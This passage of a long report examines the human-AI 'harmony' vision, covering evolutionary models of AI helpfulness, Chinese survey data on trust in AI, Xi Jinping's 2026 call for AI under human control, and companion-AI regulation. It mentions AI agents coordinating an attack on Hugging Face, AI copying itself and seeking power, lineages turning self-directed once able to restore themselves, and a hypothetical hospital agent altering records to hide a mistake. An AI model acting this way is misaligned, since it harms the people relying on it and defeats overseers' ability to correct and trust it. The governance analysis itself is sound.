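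Zeng's answer would be intrinsic alignment, which gives AI a conscience of its own, and the model offers limited support for this. Selection can only favour kinds of AI that exist, so if every lineage had some conscience, the population would shift towards the least conscientious lineage but no further. A single developer could undo this by releasing a lineage without one. Zeng's plan therefore depends on the global cooperation he insists on, since a conscience in most of the world's AI would not be enough.

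### Copies, designers and owners

Chakraborty says that AI is not literally another species, and it differs from one in ways that affect these results. AI can be copied, so its population has no natural unit. A company with enough computers can double the copies of a model in a day, and one copy that runs a power grid may matter more than a million that answer questions. Lo and Zhao avoid some of this problem by measuring computing power instead of counting copies.

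The main model has each copy choose independently, but copies can also act together. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, in which all the copies in a lineage always do the same thing. The lineage then becomes either entirely helpful or entirely self-directed. With perfectly accurate restoration and the same values as in the table of helpful shares, it turns self-directed once it can restore itself only 0.6 per cent as well as humans can. Coordination is a realistic worry. Lo and Zhao mention that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

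People also shape AI deliberately. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, selection took 600 to 2,200 training cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to bring AI close to the favoured share. Developers change their training methods far more often, so their decisions would probably matter more than selection. They can add a useful trait that selection would never have favoured. But they compete with one another, and a trait that makes a product slower or more expensive may be dropped from the next version.

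The most serious omission is ownership. The company that owns an AI usually decides whether to restore it after a failure, and it will restore a profitable system whether or not that system helped humanity. Companies also earn money from being helpful, so Lo and Zhao's assumption that help is costly is too pessimistic for services people pay for. The assumption fits better where nobody pays for the help, as with a delivery app whose customers pay for speed but not for the rider's safety.

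Representing humanity with a single number hides such conflicts. If an app makes a million customers slightly better off and a thousand riders much worse off, average welfare may rise, and the relationship between humans and AI will look mutualistic. The riders might reasonably call it parasitic and consider the company, rather than the software, to be the parasite.

Population size also doesn't measure how well anyone lives. More than 20 billion chickens are alive because people eat them and their eggs, so by this biological measure chickens have benefited enormously from humans. Growth in the human population alongside a superintelligence would not alone show that people were living well.

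### Partners without membership

The two papers give most support to the part of the harmony vision about mutual dependence. Both humans and AI can gain lasting benefits from it, provided that people act while AI still needs them. Lo and Zhao's model also gives some support to the idea of obligations on both sides, because in it AI stays helpful only if people keep their part of the bargain.

People have to find out which AI systems help them and support those ahead of the others, which is harder than showing goodwill. If they restore every AI equally, the share of helpful behaviour falls to zero. Checking is expensive and everybody gains from it, so each person has a reason to leave it to someone else. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among humans, with careful people leaving fewer descendants. That is far-fetched, but the economic problem is real, and governments can solve it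 by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors.

The charter's protection of living AI only partly fits this logic. An AI loses this protection if a court condemns it, which preserves some incentive to behave well. But in Lo and Zhao's model, a greater capacity for self-restoration removes AI's reason to help. This is another reason to drop the principle that superintelligence should protect itself, and to keep humans in charge of repairing AI for as long as possible.

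Neither model represents a superintelligence's motives, so they cannot settle whether it would be kind. They also omit how people treat animals, so they neither support nor weaken the argument for the charter based on that treatment.

Ecology and mathematical models do not support making AI a member of society either. Wheat and humans are mutualists. Wheat feeds people, and farmers have spread it across much of the world, yet wheat has no rights and does not help make the rules. Chakraborty accordingly leaves the moral status of AI open.

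## Whether people in China see AI as a partner

A partnership between humans and AI would be easier to build if many people already wanted one. Advocates often suggest that East Asians do, arguing that their cultures see AI as a partner while Western cultures see it as a rival. Zeng's 2020 slides include a short version of this claim, with the label "Most Countries in Western Society" beside "Competitors/Enemies". The same slides include a survey of 1,137 participants from all of China's provinces and ten other countries, but it was about the use of private information during the COVID-19 pandemic.

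Psychologists have since tested parts of the claim. On average, Chinese participants want a closer relationship with AI than Americans do. The evidence that Westerners see AI as an enemy is much weaker, and Japan does not fit the pattern well.

### Control or connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 116 Chinese, 127 European American and 105 African American adults. Each participant read about one imagined future system, such as an AI that runs a home, teaches, or protects wildlife. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it is for people to have control over what the AI does, and for themselves to have a sense of connection with it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores on four of the nine pairs.

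| | Chinese | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Ideal AI also needs care from people | 59% | 31% | 17% |
| Ideal AI has feelings and emotions | 82% | 44% | 24% |
| Ideal AI has autonomy | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Ideal AI interacts with people on its own terms | 52% | 20% | 20% |

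The groups differed much more over connection than over control. Cultural group accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in ratings of connection, but only 5 per cent of the variation in ratings of control. Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese average still reflects a desire for control. People who valued connection tended to value control a little less, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.24), so many wanted both.

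Most of the European Americans wanted a tool, an impersonal algorithm that works quietly in the background and has no feelings, and they did not describe an enemy either. The study therefore supports a contrast between people who want a tool and people who want something more like a partner. It also shows a difference within one Western country, since African Americans valued connection more than European Americans did.

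Ge and colleagues explain the results by differences in how people see themselves. In their theory, European Americans tend to see a person as independent and acting on the environment, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to the environment and shaped by it. In a pilot study that supported this premise, participants chose among seven pictures with arrows of different sizes between a person and the environment. Chinese participants more often preferred pictures in which the environment had the stronger influence. But the researchers put the questions about AI to a separate sample, so they could not check whether the people who preferred those pictures also wanted more connection with AI.

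The samples were small and differed in more than culture. About 70 per cent of the Chinese participants were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans, and their average age was 32, compared with 40. The researchers recruited the Chinese participants in Beijing, though they came from various regions, and a third of them failed the attention checks. The cultural differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, and also when they included the people who had failed the checks.

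### Seeing a mind in the machine

In a 2025 study covered by PsyPost, Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine tested another explanation, that people bond more easily with a chatbot if they tend to see human qualities in technology, a habit called anthropomorphism. Animism, a related belief, attributes spirit or life to things in nature.

The first of their two experiments involved 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian and 256 of European descent. Both groups expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a friend more than one with a chatbot. The gap was 1.60 standard deviations for the East Asian students and 2.85 for the students of European descent, both very large. When the chatbot was compared with a stranger instead, the gaps shrank to 0.23 and 0.99. East Asian students born outside Canada were also slightly keener on chatbots than those born there, which suggests that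 upbringing matters.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. The Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, though less than to a friend. Americans preferred the stranger to the chatbot.

Participants then read a friendly exchange of messages, after which one party reported feeling a strong emotional connection. Some participants learned that the other party was a chatbot, and others that it was a person. Americans approved of the bond with a person more than the bond with a chatbot, by 0.60 standard deviations. Among Chinese participants the difference was 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance.

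Like the Americans, the Japanese approved less when the other party was a chatbot. They were also more unnerved than the Americans, whether the exchange was with a chatbot or a person. These results make it harder to generalize about East Asia as a whole, particularly since Japan supplied the precedent for AI as a "quasi-member" of society. Matsuo may be right that readers of *Astro Boy* can easily imagine a machine in society, but they could do so without approving of a friendship with it.

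The researchers also predicted that a chatbot, compared with a human partner, would unnerve Americans more than Chinese people, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

Chinese participants scored highest on an eight-question scale of how much people anthropomorphize technology, followed by Japanese participants. These scores accounted for some of the difference from Americans in how much people expected to enjoy a chatbot, even when the researchers controlled for animism and exposure to advanced technology. But they measured everything at one time, so enjoying chatbots could also lead people to see minds in them.

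The cultural roots of the habit are less certain. The two groups of students in Canada did not differ in animism, and anthropomorphism in general did not explain their attitudes. Only one question about robot consciousness did, and the researchers picked out that question afterwards. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* adds some support, since its Chinese participants saw a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than its American participants did, but no more competent.

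If the explanation is right, it is a problem for Zeng, who thinks today's AI understands nothing. In his view, people who warm to a chatbot because they think it understands them are ready for partnership partly because of a mistake, and correcting the mistake might make them less ready.

### What people mean by trust

Most figures on Chinese enthusiasm for AI come from large international surveys about products, work and the economy. For example, the public relations firm Edelman (2025) asked employees how they felt about the growing use of AI in the workplace, on a five-point scale from rejecting it to embracing it. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* gives the same poll's national results for trust.

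University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives results for China from a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and The New Times reports some of the study's global averages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents results from a spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos.

| What people said about AI | China | Comparison |
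|---|---|---|
| They trust it (Telum Media, from Edelman's poll) | 87% | US 32%, UK 36%, Germany 39% |
| They are willing to trust it (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | 68% | 46% globally |
| It will save them time (Stanford HAI, from Ipsos) | 78% | 56% globally |

Ipsos also asked whether people agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China, 78 per cent agreed in 2022. By 2025 the share had risen to about 87 per cent, compared with 59 per cent globally.

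The two Chinese figures for trust, 87 and 68 per cent, differ because "trust" can mean several things. In the University of Melbourne's questions about trust at work, trust meant relying on AI's output for decisions and being comfortable giving AI the information it needs. People can trust a calculator in this way without seeing it as a partner. They can also distrust AI because it makes mistakes or because they dislike the company behind it, so Americans' low trust in AI is not evidence that they see it as an enemy.

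Chinese respondents also report high trust in general. Edelman (2026) asked people how much they trust global companies from particular countries "to do what is right". In China, 90 per cent trusted domestic companies and 73 per cent trusted foreign ones, compared with 60 and 44 per cent in the United States. The gap between the two countries is about 30 points for companies and 55 for AI. As a rough estimate, a general tendency to express trust could account for half of the gap over AI, which would leave the other half unexplained.

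China's high trust in AI may have an economic explanation rather than a Confucian or Buddhist one. Reported use of AI at work exceeds 80 per cent in China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Stanford HAI finds similarly high trust in all five. These countries have little religious or philosophical heritage in common, but the report calls them all emerging economies, where people may associate new technology with rising incomes. Japan shares much more of China's philosophical heritage but is less trusting than the United States in Edelman's company figures, which put Japanese trust at 58 per cent for domestic companies and 29 per cent for foreign ones.

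Some of the trust looks careless. In China, 78 per cent of employees who used AI had relied on its output at work without checking its accuracy, compared with 66 per cent globally. AI had led 73 per cent to make mistakes in their work, compared with 56 per cent globally. Someone who accepts whatever a machine produces resembles the mean man of the *Analects*, who conforms, more than a partner in harmony.

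Many people in China are optimistic about AI but also want it regulated. Only 10 per cent of the Chinese respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but 67 per cent were concerned about bad outcomes and 63 per cent thought regulation necessary, though 69 per cent thought current safeguards were sufficient. The Jamestown Foundation (2024), an American research institute, published a survey of students at elite Chinese universities in which 80 per cent agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society". Nearly 91 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

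People in China also worry about some harms from AI far more than others. In a University College London survey reported by the South China Morning Post (2026), fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents feared that AI would make jobs harder to find, and about a third expected it to create more high-skilled work.

### Products, companions and members

Optimism about AI products, comfort with AI companions, and support for admitting AI to society with claims of its own are different attitudes. Researchers have measured optimism about AI products in China repeatedly in large samples. They have measured comfort with AI companions in a few experiments, mostly by asking about imagined conversations. They have hardly measured support for admitting AI to society.

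Suppose a woman in Chengdu uses AI to translate documents at work and talks to a chatbot about her day every evening. She would count as trusting AI in Edelman's poll and as comfortable with an AI companion in Folk's experiment. She might still be angry if the company refused to delete her chatbot and its record of her secrets on the grounds that the chatbot had a right to exist.

Her evening conversations might not express a wish for a wider society. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* speculates that socially anxious people in China may trust chatbots more because chatbots do not judge them, which matters in a culture that values *mianzi*, or face. If so, some people turn to AI because they find other people hard to deal with, which would be closer to Zhao Tingyang's fear that humans will lose interest in one another than to Zeng's hope for a larger community.

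The little direct evidence about what people in China think AI is owed suggests that most do not see it as a member of society. In a 2012 survey by Makoto Nakada, only a minority of respondents in China, Japan and Thailand favoured legal rights for robots. The survey predates today's chatbots by a decade, so opinion may have changed. American respondents in a later survey were no more supportive. Researchers in the United States have repeatedly asked the public about the moral standing of AI that can feel, but Chinese results on that question are scarce.

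The 59 per cent of Chinese participants in Ge's study who preferred an AI that needs care come closest to endorsing duties on both sides. But they were saying which design they would like, and people who enjoy feeding a virtual pet usually feel free to switch it off. Researchers could learn more by asking about duties that would burden people, such as whether a company should need a court's permission to delete a conscious AI that had broken no law, and whether the respondent would pay higher electricity bills to keep it running.

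### Who answers, and what they hear about AI

Stanford HAI warns, in discussing the University of Melbourne's study, that online surveys in emerging economies tend to include too many young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. Such controls help when the sample includes some older and less educated people, but they cannot show what people who never go online think. The Chinese figures from Ipsos may also be hard for outsiders to check, since the company gave them to Stanford HAI and may not have included them in its published reports.

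The government promotes AI as a national priority and controls the main news media, so people in China hear a lot about its benefits. Some may also hesitate to criticise an official priority in a survey, although none of these surveys measured how many do. In an online survey of 738 people in China, those who watched more television or used the messaging app WeChat more saw greater benefits in AI and supported policies promoting it more strongly. Newspaper readers saw fewer benefits and were less supportive.

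State influence alone cannot explain this pattern, because the party supervises both newspapers and television. Newspaper readers may differ from other people in age or education, or newspapers may cover problems more.

National averages also hide conflicts between groups. Ge and colleagues note that some Chinese regions are more individualistic than others, and their own participants had fairly high incomes. The 87 per cent who trust AI and the 13 per cent who do not might include both programmers who save an hour a day with AI and delivery riders whose app has just given them less time for each delivery. A poll that reported these groups' answers separately would show more about whether people see AI as a partner than another national average would.

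## The Chinese leadership's position: a trusted tool under human control

Outsiders used to know Xi Jinping's views on AI mostly from summaries of closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. On 17 July 2026 he set them out publicly in a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi asks how humans should get along with thinking machines and calls for AI to be a trusted tool that is always under human control. He does not describe AI as a partner or a member of society.

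### The speech in Chinese and English

The official English version is accurate on the main points, but some phrases have a different emphasis in Chinese.

| Chinese | Official English | More literally |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ | "How to get along with thinking machines?" | When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them? |
| 人工智能应当成为人类的可信工具 | "AI should be a trusted tool for humanity" | AI should become a trustworthy tool of humanity |
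| 用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能的价值观 | "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values" | The same |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | [The faster AI advances,] the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control |

Xi's verb in the first line, *xiangchu* (相处), is an everyday word for getting along with a colleague or relative, and Chinese speakers also use it for how people relate to nature. The newsletter Sinocism keeps this sense in its own translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) uses "coexist" instead, which may remind English readers of Zeng's vocabulary.

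Xi uses the word *gongsheng* once in the speech, in a remark about the economy. He says China has built an environment in which all kinds of entities "live and prosper together" (共生共荣), apparently meaning companies and others in the AI industry. He does not use the word *hexie* (harmony).

"Trusted" describes people's attitude to AI, whereas *kexin* (可信) means that people can safely rely on it. Surveys in China find high trust in AI and much unchecked use of it at work, but that trust doesn't make AI *kexin*, so AI still has to become the tool Xi wants.

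In the last line, Xi says that how urgently safeguards are needed depends on how fast AI develops. He also says people must judge the right "measure" (尺度) of regulation precisely, which implies that there can be too much regulation as well as too little.

Xi assumes that humans set the values and AI follows them, a one-way alignment that Zeng and colleagues reject. The party uses "humanity's common values" to mean peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom, which China's Foreign Ministry lists in its text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

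Xi's answer to the question about thinking machines is also narrower than the question. He asks four questions and then makes four points, but the points do not match the questions one to one. The sentence about a trusted tool belongs to his second point, on risk. He says how to keep a thinking machine safe, but not how people should treat one or what living with it might do to families and friendships. Elsewhere he calls AI an asset of all humanity and compares it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. This is the closest he comes to describing AI as a living companion, though the comparison still implies human control, since a rider directs the horse.

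### Human-machine collaboration since 2017

Xi also mentions "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同), which has been a stock phrase of Chinese industrial policy for nine years, though it can sound like a step towards partnership.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for new-generation AI. One of its aims was a data-driven intelligent economy with human-machine collaboration, integration across sectors, and joint creation and sharing. In August 2025 the State Council repeated the last three phrases in its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and applied them to society as well. In 2026 Xi listed the same three phrases, in the same order, as features of intelligent technologies.

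In these documents, collaboration is a way of organising work. A warehouse worker collaborates with a sorting robot in this sense, without anyone having to decide what people owe the robot. The 2017 plan included research on combining human judgement with machine computation. AI Plus gives the example of AI study companions and AI teachers working alongside human ones, and sets a target of more than 70 per cent use for smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

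AI Plus, a State Council policy, even uses the phrase "human-machine symbiosis" (人机共生) in a heading about the governance of society. The measures under it include modernising city infrastructure and using AI in government services, so *gongsheng* between humans and machines here refers only to better-equipped administration.

In May 2026 three government bodies issued opinions on AI agents to help carry out AI Plus. In Sinocism's translation, the opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and class them as a form of AI "products and services". For policy purposes, an agent can therefore act with considerable autonomy and still be something a company sells.

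Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin sees more in the phrase. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of outside specialists, she says the speech expresses a vision, developed over a decade, of humans learning to collaborate with machine intelligence. She is right about the continuity, but the benefits she says the leadership hopes for from this collaboration are growth, development and social wellbeing, all of which a good tool could provide.

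### From controllability to loss of control

"Controllable" (可控) has been in Chinese AI policy just as long. The 2017 plan called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. But the word need not mean that a machine will obey people. Arcesati points out that control can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A decade ago, for example, Chinese regulators wanted banks to buy "secure and controllable" computer equipment, and foreign suppliers feared that this meant Chinese equipment.

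The 2023 initiative, which Xi proposed, called for AI to be safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, and required developers to ensure that it always remains under human control. The national expert committee had already used the Chinese clause, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, in its 2021 norms, and Xi repeated it word for word in his 2026 speech. China also included the four qualities in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) and resubmitted the initiative to a UN commission in November 2025 (China, 2025).

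Loss of control (失控) is a different worry, about systems that people believed they controlled. In the first AI safety governance framework, published in September 2024, experts working under the internet regulator listed a future risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. In version 2.0, published in September 2025, they added "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) to the framework's principles. Xi's speech contains both parts of this principle, the trustworthy tool and the measures against loss of control.

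A leader's speech has more authority than the framework, which is technical guidance. According to Arcesati, Xi had warned of loss of control in January 2026, in a Politburo discussion of future technologies in general. July was the first known time he applied the warning to AI specifically.

The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) notes in a commentary that "safe and controllable" is the first of four basic principles in the May 2026 opinions on agents. It explains that an agent operates a computer directly and often has wide permissions, so a fault does more damage than a wrong answer would. A faulty agent could make mistaken trades, disrupt machinery or leak private data.

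Xue Lan, who chaired the national expert committee in 2019, discussed the security of AI agents on a panel at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he said researchers had found security problems in 36.8 per cent of the 3,984 add-on "skills" they examined for the agent tool OpenClaw. Xue wants to isolate an agent's permissions, monitor everything it does and run it in a secure environment, so that people can verify, interrupt and trace its actions. For example, an agent that books train tickets would get access to a calendar and a payment account with a low limit, but not to the rest of its owner's computer.

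On the day of Xi's speech, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed an international initiative on AI agents. It deals mainly with getting agents from different companies and countries to work together through common identification methods, interfaces and standards. According to CADE Project's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), the initiative is not binding and also includes cybersecurity measures, ethical requirements and the protection of human dignity. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) mentions safety governance over an agent's whole life cycle.

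The two aims of this initiative can conflict. If agents everywhere can communicate, a hijacked agent can reach many more systems. Common identification would help investigators find the agent responsible, but the kind of isolation Xue recommends would do more to contain the damage.

### The case for a permanent tool

The fullest argument for treating AI as a tool appeared two days before Xi's speech in *Qiushi*, the party's leading journal of theory. The title of the essay, Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), means "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans". Wen Ping (文平) is a pen name used for commentaries. The argument runs as follows:

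1. Machines embody human powers. As Marx held, they exist to extend people's abilities and liberate their labour.
2. AI is no exception, however complex the model or large the computing cluster. It is human labour in material form and an extension of the human intellect.
3. Some people nevertheless treat algorithms as the standard for decisions, and think algorithms should guide business, society and the design of institutions.
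4. If AI then decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question it, people become data points for it to process.
5. People should therefore put technology back in its place as a tool, through laws, ethics reviews, company accountability and public education.

Wen supports this with a distinction from the *Book of Changes* between the Way (*dao*) and the implement (*qi*). When the Way governs implements, people can use them fully, but when implements replace the Way, the Way is lost. Wen also cites Confucius's saying that the noble man is not a tool. Unlike Di Toro, Wen applies it only to people, as advice to cultivate broad knowledge and virtue.

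| Question | Wen Ping | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | An extension of human labour and intellect | A tool today, possibly a form of life later |
| What is the main danger? | People give up their judgement to algorithms | AI acts without understanding harm, or becomes too powerful to correct |
| Whose values should guide it? | People-centred values at every stage of development | Human values at first, then values that humans and superintelligence shape together |
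| What should people do? | Make rules, assign responsibility and educate the public | Keep outside oversight and develop empathy and a conscience in AI |
| Who should become like the noble man? | People | People, and perhaps future AGI |
| Who benefits? | Humans, through their free and all-round development | Humans, other living things and living AI |

Wen and Zeng agree that today's AI systems are tools. Zeng expects some future AI to become more than a tool, while Wen holds that AI will remain a tool forever because humans made it.

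Those grounds are weak, because a thing's origin does not determine what it can become. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer, its suffering would be real even though human labour produced the machine. Wen never discusses such a machine. The essay is about present systems and the people who idolize them, so "forever" may be emphasis more than a considered view about machine minds. Xi does not use the word in his sentence about the trusted tool.

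The argument about power is much stronger because it holds whether or not AI has a mind. A delivery rider cannot understand or question the app that sets his time limit, and he would still have no way to appeal if the app had a conscience.

Wen blames the worship of efficiency on Western instrumental rationalism, but Chinese platforms competing for Chinese customers produced the same result. Wen also assigns duties to companies, platforms and developers but none specifically to government bodies that use AI, even though a citizen denied a benefit by a government algorithm would need an explanation as much as the rider does.

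The essay also allows AI no role between master and tool. Wen writes that technology must not become the *zhuzai* (主宰), or dominating force, and that human emotion, thought and creativity must always be the *zhuzai* of AI. A partner in Zeng's sense would be neither master nor tool. Officials might distrust such a role, since a partner with rights could delay the people who want to stop it.

### Symbiosis with humans in charge

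Writers and former officials close to the state also speak of symbiosis, though they place humans firmly above AI. Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the same panel as Xue Lan in March 2026. He wanted AI development to move from anxiety about AGI towards "human-machine co-evolution" (人机协同进化). He listed this alongside AI that creates jobs, uses less energy and benefits all countries.

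Co-evolution in biology means that each species adapts to the other. Li's version is more one-sided, since he said that humans must take the leading role and define the future of AI, and that AI must not develop the ability to define the future of humans. This resembles dog breeding, in which breeders and dogs have changed each other but only the breeders decide which dogs reproduce, more than the joint shaping of values that Zeng proposes.

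Xi wants AI to stay under control, but Li went further and wants to prevent AI from even acquiring the ability to escape that control. A superintelligence as Zeng and colleagues imagine it would almost certainly have that ability and would refrain from using it out of conscience. Taken literally, Li's condition would prohibit the partner that co-evolution might otherwise produce.

Xiang Jiuyu, a professor of Marxism at Wuhan University and chief expert at its institute for research on mainstream ideology, argues in *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization Of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) that human wisdom and machine intelligence are together producing a new kind of culture. "Spiritual civilisation" is a party term for culture, education and morals, as opposed to material wealth. Xiang writes that the new culture's guiding value is harmonious *gongsheng* (和合共生), which humans and machines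 reach through consensus, shared feeling, joint creation and joint evaluation.

Shared feeling and joint evaluation sound close to Zeng's empathic AI and co-alignment, but Xiang warns of a "reversal of sovereignty" (主权反转), in which machines come to dominate people. He traces the risk to growing dependence on machines, the power of algorithms over communication, machine intervention in human thinking and blurred moral boundaries. He proposes returning to people-centred values, improving governance and strengthening people's own abilities. Xiang wants to restore human authority, whereas Sun and Wang, who fear much the same reversal, would treat both humans and AI as subjects.

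Xiang's article appeared in May 2026, two months before Xi's speech, so neither he nor Li was responding to it. One was a former vice-minister and the other a specialist in party ideology, and both wrote of symbiosis without proposing membership or rights for AI. Officials who call AI a tool don't need to ban the word "symbiosis", because it can describe people and tools working closely together.

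In August 2026, a People's Daily article on Xi's speech quoted Confucius on seeking harmony without uniformity, another of the philosophers' favourite ideas. Advocates of partnership apply the saying to humans and machines, but the article applies it to civilisations and political systems.

### Safety, judgement or political control

The term "human control" does not specify which humans are in control or what they are protecting. Specialists in the DigiChina forum interpret the speech in several ways.

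Xi may have become more worried about AI safety in the technical sense. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to put safety near the end of their remarks on AI, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. She thinks the leadership saw the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has more reason to take the dangers seriously and to convince foreign audiences that it does. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

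The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) gives this reading some support. Inherent risks could include flaws in a model itself, as opposed to harm from people misusing it. Arcesati thinks the wording might reflect greater worry about unpredictable behaviour, but finds no clear sign that the leadership shares the international concern with alignment. Xi had already called for the same safeguards at a Politburo study session in April 2025: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

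Drawing on the *Qiushi* essay, Arcesati also suggests that the party may have a wider idea of control that includes protecting human judgement and power in everyday life. On this reading, people are already losing control when a doctor approves whatever a diagnostic program recommends, even if the program works exactly as its makers intended. Technical alignment would not solve that problem, since a perfectly obedient system could still make its users passive.

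The third reading is political. In the 2023 initiative, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system and social order. A government that sees uncontrolled information as a threat could consider a chatbot out of control if it criticises the government, even if the chatbot is safe by every technical measure. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting, for example, Taiwan's development of a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters.

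The three concerns can coexist, but they lead to different actions. Suppose an agent that assigns beds in a city's hospitals changes its own records to hide a mistake. An engineer concerned with safety would try to find out why it hid the mistake. Someone concerned with human judgement would ask why no nurse or doctor had noticed. An official concerned with political control might first try to keep the story out of the news, which would make it harder for other hospitals to learn of the fault.

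The published texts most directly support the concern for human judgement, because Wen argues for it at length, while only a few phrases suggest a new concern with safety. Later rules will be better evidence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. Rules that followed Xue's call to move from the safety of content to that of behaviour would be a clearer sign of a new concern with safety, since checking what a model is allowed to say does little to prevent an agent from acting on its own.

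### The same formula in diplomacy

Chinese leaders repeated the demand for human control through the autumn of 2026. According to China's account of the White House talks in September, Xi told President Donald Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI's development under human control (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

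Premier Li Qiang came closer to the *Qiushi* essay's position in a speech at Wuzhen on 3 November. He asked countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines and warned against letting people become "mere appendages of technology", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Marx had described the factory worker as an appendage of the machine, and Wen feared that human labour would become an appendage of data labelling and process optimisation. Li's remark is further evidence that the leadership worries about how AI affects people as well as what it might do by itself.

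Xi repeated the formula when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing Xinhua, quotes him as saying that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. In September, the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Such a channel requires much less agreement about how to regulate AI.

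Xi and Trump may also have reached an understanding on military AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The evidence for China's commitment is therefore Bessent's account.

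China's position that AI should remain under human control would be especially hard to uphold in military use. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would still take part in the decision, but would have little chance to check whether the machine was wrong.

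## Companion AI and the legal standing of machines in China

Chinese regulators have also had to decide how much control people should keep over chatbots they treat as friends, partners or relatives. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Humanlike AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. They bind the companies that provide such services and the app stores that distribute them.

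By then many people were using these products. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, users had created lovers modelled on television characters and imitations of dead relatives with customised voices. CGTN (2026) reports that an official of the internet regulator saw benefits in education and elderly care but worried about data security, bias and the mental well-being of minors.

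### Which services the rules cover

The Measures apply to AI services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these also involve such interaction. A program that drafts emails is therefore outside the rules, but it could come under them if it also comforted its user every night.

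The December 2025 draft covered any humanlike service with "emotional interaction" and listed no exclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this could mean only companions or virtually all chatbots, and that how burdensome the draft was would depend largely on which it meant. The final text is narrower but does not define "sustained". The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) still find its concepts unclear and recommend a general definition with a list of examples.

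### What companies owe their users

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must use pop-up messages to repeat that AI generates the conversation. They must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this reminder as being only for dependent users, but Article 18 does not limit it to them.

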